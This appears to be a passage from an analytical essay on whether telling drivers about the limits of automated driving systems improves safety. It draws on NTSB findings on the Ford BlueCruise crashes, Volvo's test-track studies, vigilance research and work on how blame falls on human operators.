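Limiting speed might have helped more. With the same delay and braking as in the earlier stopping example, a car needs about 102 m to stop from 72 mph and 44 m from 45 mph. The Fords could adjust their speed to the posted limit automatically, but BlueCruise did not require drivers to use this function, and drivers could set it to allow up to 20 mph over the limit. In Philadelphia, where the limit was 45 mph, that setting would have allowed 65 mph, from which the car needs 85 m to stop. The NTSB recommended that Ford keep automatic emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use,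 and choose speed tolerances that account for the system's capabilities, the traffic and the complexity of the road.

The NTSB also wrote that expecting drivers to understand the limits of emergency braking while assessing the risks of speeding "is not an effective safety strategy". This objection applies to the argument for awareness too, at least where the maker could build the limit into the car.

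According to the NTSB, lack of familiarity with the system was not a factor in either crash. The agency explains that drivers learn through use which situations a system can handle, such as a straight road with little traffic, and may then stop paying attention. This fits Walker and colleagues' point that a driver can cover long distances and still know only one kind of situation. A driver whose familiarity with BlueCruise is limited in this way may not expect it to miss a stopped car at night.

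Other evidence suggests that some drivers did misunderstand the system. The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* describes confidential Ford documents from 2018–19, when BlueCruise was still in development. The documents show that some drivers did not understand how to use certain features, stopped watching the road or failed to respond to warnings. Ford replied that it had improved the graphics and messages before launch, and that neither customer feedback nor its own research had shown confusion since.

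According to Skores (2026) in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*, Ford also pointed out that the investigation found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise. This is compatible with the NTSB's criticism, since a system can work as designed and still be unable to handle a stopped car at night.

### Whether a plain rule would be enough

Even where a person has to be in charge, they may not need to know what the system can currently do. A rule such as "Do not use it in fog" is easy to remember and requires no display. In the worked example, a driver who never used the system in glare would avoid 12.5 of its 26 failures per 1,000 situations without knowing any success rates. A commander can similarly follow a rule against firing an anti-radiation missile where civilian transmitters are operating.

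A rule like this still needs a threshold. One driver may switch the system off in light mist, when it still works well. Another may think "fog" means being unable to see the car ahead, and leave the system on long after its detection distance has fallen below its stopping distance. The rule could specify a minimum visibility, but drivers would need a way to judge it.

Rules about weather also don't cover conditions that the user can't see. Suppose dirt covers part of the camera in 2% of clear-weather situations, and the car then succeeds only 60% of the time. In 1,000 clear-weather situations, the camera would be dirty in 20, and the car would fail in 8 of those. If its overall success rate in clear weather is 99%, as in the worked example, it would fail 10 times in total. Dirt would therefore cause 8 of the 10 failures, and a driver who followed the rules about fog and glare perfectly would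 avoid none of those 8. A message about the camera would help this driver more than another rule about the weather.

The best defence of the third premise is that a plain rule, such as "not in fog", summarises someone else's knowledge. Whoever writes the rule should first compare the system's performance in fog and in clear air, and revise the rule when an update changes either. The user then needs to know only what the rule leaves out, which may be very little for a system with one obvious weakness but is likely to be much more for a system with several weaknesses the user cannot see.

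### Whether interfaces and training can supply the knowledge

The evidence for the fourth premise is mixed. In simulators, drivers adjusted their behavior when displays correctly showed what the car could do, and half an hour of training improved drivers' knowledge for some days. But there is little evidence that displays or training change what people do on real roads months later, and a display can't show a limit that the system fails to detect.

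Expectations also come from sources that a display's designer does not control. Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson studied how drivers' perceptions and expectations affected their use of a car that appeared to have both level 2 and level 3 automation. They argue that the problem of misuse "extends beyond UI design". *Preface to the Special Issue*, which introduces research on driver monitoring, describes mode confusion and incorrect mental models as common problems with level 2 systems.

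Warnings can lose their meaning if they come too often. The NTSB cites a study of everyday driving in level 2 cars that required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. On average, drivers received the first hands-off warning every 3.2 miles, or about every three minutes at 65 mph. These drivers had presumably learned that they could let go between warnings. Drivers also can't use a warning that appears this often, in all conditions, to judge whether the car is sensing worse than usual.

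These are good reasons to doubt that more information always helps, but the premise requires only that makers can give users some useful knowledge they would otherwise lack. Often this knowledge is quite specific. On Air France 447, for example, none of the messages on the display identified the problem, but a message that the speed readings disagreed would have done so.

### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

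The best-known evidence against the fifth premise is Volvo Cars' inflatable-car study, mentioned earlier. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers, all Volvo employees whose work did not involve developing automation. They supervised a car that steered and kept its distance from the car ahead almost perfectly at up to 70 km/h.

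After 30 minutes, the car ahead swerved around an obstacle in the lane, either a stationary inflatable car or a full garbage bag. In the first experiment, the automated car braked by itself. In the other two, with 76 drivers, it neither braked nor gave a warning, and the driver had to intervene.

These 76 drivers had received far more instruction than a typical car buyer. Sixteen had read detailed instructions, and 60 had attended classroom training that included videos of what to do, about a week earlier. The researchers told them to supervise continuously and gave examples of situations the car could not handle, including objects in the lane. Drivers who looked away too much received reminders, which kept their eyes on the road.

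Even so, 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the obstacle. With this sample size, the true rate could be from about 19% to 39%. Victor and colleagues conclude that engagement is mainly a matter of understanding the need to act, more than of watching the road or holding the wheel.

*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) analysed the same 76 drivers in more detail. The obstacle first came into view about 11 seconds before the car would reach it, when the road passed over a crest. The car ahead then hid it again until the driver was about 3 seconds, or 60 m, from hitting it. Thirty of the drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel, but this did not lead to earlier responses or fewer crashes. Some of those who crashed never put their hands on the wheel.

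The interviews explain much of this. Of the drivers who crashed, 95% said they had expected the car to act, although the researchers had told them it might not. And 77% had not realised they needed to act, or had realised too late. All the drivers who crashed reported high trust in the car's ability to handle the obstacle.

These results seriously challenge the view that telling drivers about a limit is enough. They count more against the premise that training can supply the necessary knowledge than against the premise that people who have that knowledge can act in time. The drivers who crashed had heard about the limit but still expected the car to avoid the obstacle, so their understanding of what it would do at that moment was not calibrated.

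All the drivers with low trust in the car avoided the obstacle, which suggests that people who expected to have to act had enough time. But drivers rated their trust after the event, so some who had just crashed may have reported high trust to explain the crash. The car was also going only 70 km/h, and at 108 km/h the last 60 m would have left two seconds instead of three.

The experiments did not include a display of what the car had detected. If a screen had shown an empty lane while the driver could see a garbage bag, some of the drivers who crashed might have realised sooner that the car would not brake. But they would have had to look at the screen in the last three seconds, when it is risky to look away from the road.

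Other experiments show that supervising automation can delay responses and that attentive drivers may still crash. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* compared drivers' responses to hazards in a simulator. In all three events that required action, drivers started to respond later with hands-off automation than when driving manually, and had less time left before a collision. Most manual drivers had started to respond before the hazard fully developed.

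Louw et al. (2016) varied how engaged 75 drivers were during simulated level 2 driving, for instance by hiding the road behind artificial fog or giving them another task. When the researchers then asked them to attend to a developing event, the groups first looked in different places, but these differences disappeared within a second. The groups did not differ in how often they crashed, but with about 15 people per group, the experiment could have detected only a large difference.

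### Vigilance and the ironies of automation

Victor and colleagues had to remind drivers to watch the road. Psychologists have studied such lapses of attention since the Second World War. Norman Mackworth investigated why British radar operators missed more targets as their watch went on. In his best-known experiment, people watched a pointer that moved around a dial in equal steps and had to report an occasional double step. They missed more of these after the first half-hour.

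Reliable automation makes it harder for users to stay aware because so little happens. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people monitor an automated system while doing two other tasks by hand in a flight simulation. Participants detected far fewer of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it alternated between high and low. This effect did not appear when monitoring was their only task.

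This result offers some support for displays. Seeing a system's reliability vary seems to keep people alert, but a car drives as smoothly in fog as in clear weather. A display that changes when the car's sensing does could make that variation visible.

The BlueCruise crash in San Antonio shows that a driver's attention can lapse even when the car monitors it. In the last five seconds, the driver looked at the centre screen for four seconds and at the road for one, in glances of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. At 75 mph, the car travels about 13 m in 0.4 seconds. He had received alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, but each short glance at the road reset the timer for the next alert.

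Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, requires a stricter monitor for its top ratings. The monitor must respond when the driver has looked away for a total of 10 seconds out of 30, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The NTSB estimates that the San Antonio driver had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, so such a monitor should have alerted him. It can measure where drivers look, but the Volvo experiments show that a driver can look straight at an obstacle and still not respond.

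In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation often leaves people with tasks they are poorly suited to. Designers automate because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave the operator whatever they could not automate, including monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails. The operator gets less practice because the system normally does the work, yet has to take over in unusual situations that need more than ordinary skill. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most investment in training.

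She also argued that people cannot watch effectively for rare abnormalities for more than about half an hour, so an alarm has to do it for them. But then somebody has to notice when the alarm isn't working, and the same is true of a car's visibility monitor.

Bainbridge thought that automatic systems should fail obviously. A system that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until the operator can no longer recover. Failing obviously seems to conflict with robustness, which means continuing at a lower level of service. A system could do both if it kept running but noticeably changed its behaviour, for instance by slowing down in fog.

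Later research broadly supports Bainbridge. Victor and colleagues cite Onnasch and colleagues, who found in a meta-analysis of 18 studies that as the degree of automation increased, people did better at routine work but were less aware of the situation and found it harder to recover when the automation failed.

The best reply is that designers can make supervision easier instead of demanding more vigilance. In some level 2 cars, the driver and the system steer together. According to the NTSB, these cars hold their lane less precisely, and drivers notice this and stay more engaged. This design works only where drivers have to keep their hands on the wheel, and buyers may prefer a car that steers more smoothly.

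### Decisions with time and decisions without

The fifth premise covers decisions with very different time limits. A person who knows how a system performs in fog can use that knowledge the evening before a trip, while the fog is thickening, or when an obstacle appears.

| Decision | Time available | What the person has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to rely on the system on a route with forecast fog | Hours | How well it works in fog |
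| Whether to slow down as fog thickens | About 40 seconds in the earlier display example | That its detection distance is approaching its stopping distance |
| Whether to brake when the car ahead swerves | About 3 seconds in the experiments by Victor and colleagues | That the system may not brake |

Objections based on reaction time and vigilance apply mainly to the last decision. They hardly apply to a commander who decides in the morning not to deploy a weapon near civilian transmitters, or to an accountant who checks an agent's work before filing a tax return. For these decisions, the main question is whether the knowledge exists and is correct.

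For decisions in the middle, several things have to go right in succession. As an illustration, suppose a car's monitor detects 90% of degraded periods, the driver notices 90% of its warnings, knows what to do after 80% of those, and acts in time in 80% of the remaining cases. The warnings then lead to the right action in

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 52%

of degraded periods. If the car slowed down by itself, it would do so in 90% of them. In the 10% that the monitor misses, neither the warning nor the automatic slowing helps, and safety depends on a driver who can see the fog and knows what it does to the camera.

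This comparison favours letting the system act where it can assess itself, and teaching users about the conditions it is likely to miss. It does not justify relying on a person's awareness for decisions that must be made within two or three seconds.

### Whether informing users shifts blame to them

Even if all five premises held, informing users could expose them to unfair blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used cases such as Air France 447 to argue that people tend to blame the nearest human operator for failures the operator had little control over. She compared the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its maker.

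The Uber crash of 2018 may be another. *Preface to the Special Issue* reports that the backup driver was watching television on her phone when the test car killed a pedestrian. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment and was sentenced to three years' probation, while prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Yet Uber had not designed the car to alert her when its software had trouble classifying the pedestrian. The driver was clearly at fault for watching her phone, but her job also required the kind of monitoring that people are known to do badly.

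Keeping users informed could make it easier to blame them unfairly. A carmaker whose display had shown "obstacle detection limited" could argue that the driver knew and accepted the risk, even if the message came too late or the driver could not have known what it implied. Carmakers would then have a reason to warn about everything to protect themselves in court, and users would learn to ignore the warnings.

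However, withholding information would not protect users. The Uber driver was blamed even though the warning came far too late to act on, and Tesla can already argue that drivers are responsible because it gives them a general instruction to be ready at all times. A specific warning at least gives the user a chance to avoid the crash.

Records of warnings can also be used as evidence against the maker. The NTSB recommended that US regulators require new level 2 cars to record whether the system was available, which alerts it gave and which of its safety functions had faults. Such a record could show that a car gave its driver no alert, or gave one too late for the driver to respond.

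The law can also separate informing users from blaming them. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat of an authorised self-driving car cannot be prosecuted for how it drives itself. That protection ends once the car has signalled the person to take over and allowed them time to do so. The Act does not extend this protection to level 2 cars, whose drivers remain responsible throughout.

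For those drivers, a court or investigator could compare the time between the alert and the impact with the time people need to respond. If the alert came two seconds before impact, and drivers take about 2.7 seconds on average to respond, it would be unreasonable to blame the driver for not responding in time. The driver might still be at fault for looking at a phone beforehand, and the maker for designing a car that gave so little warning.
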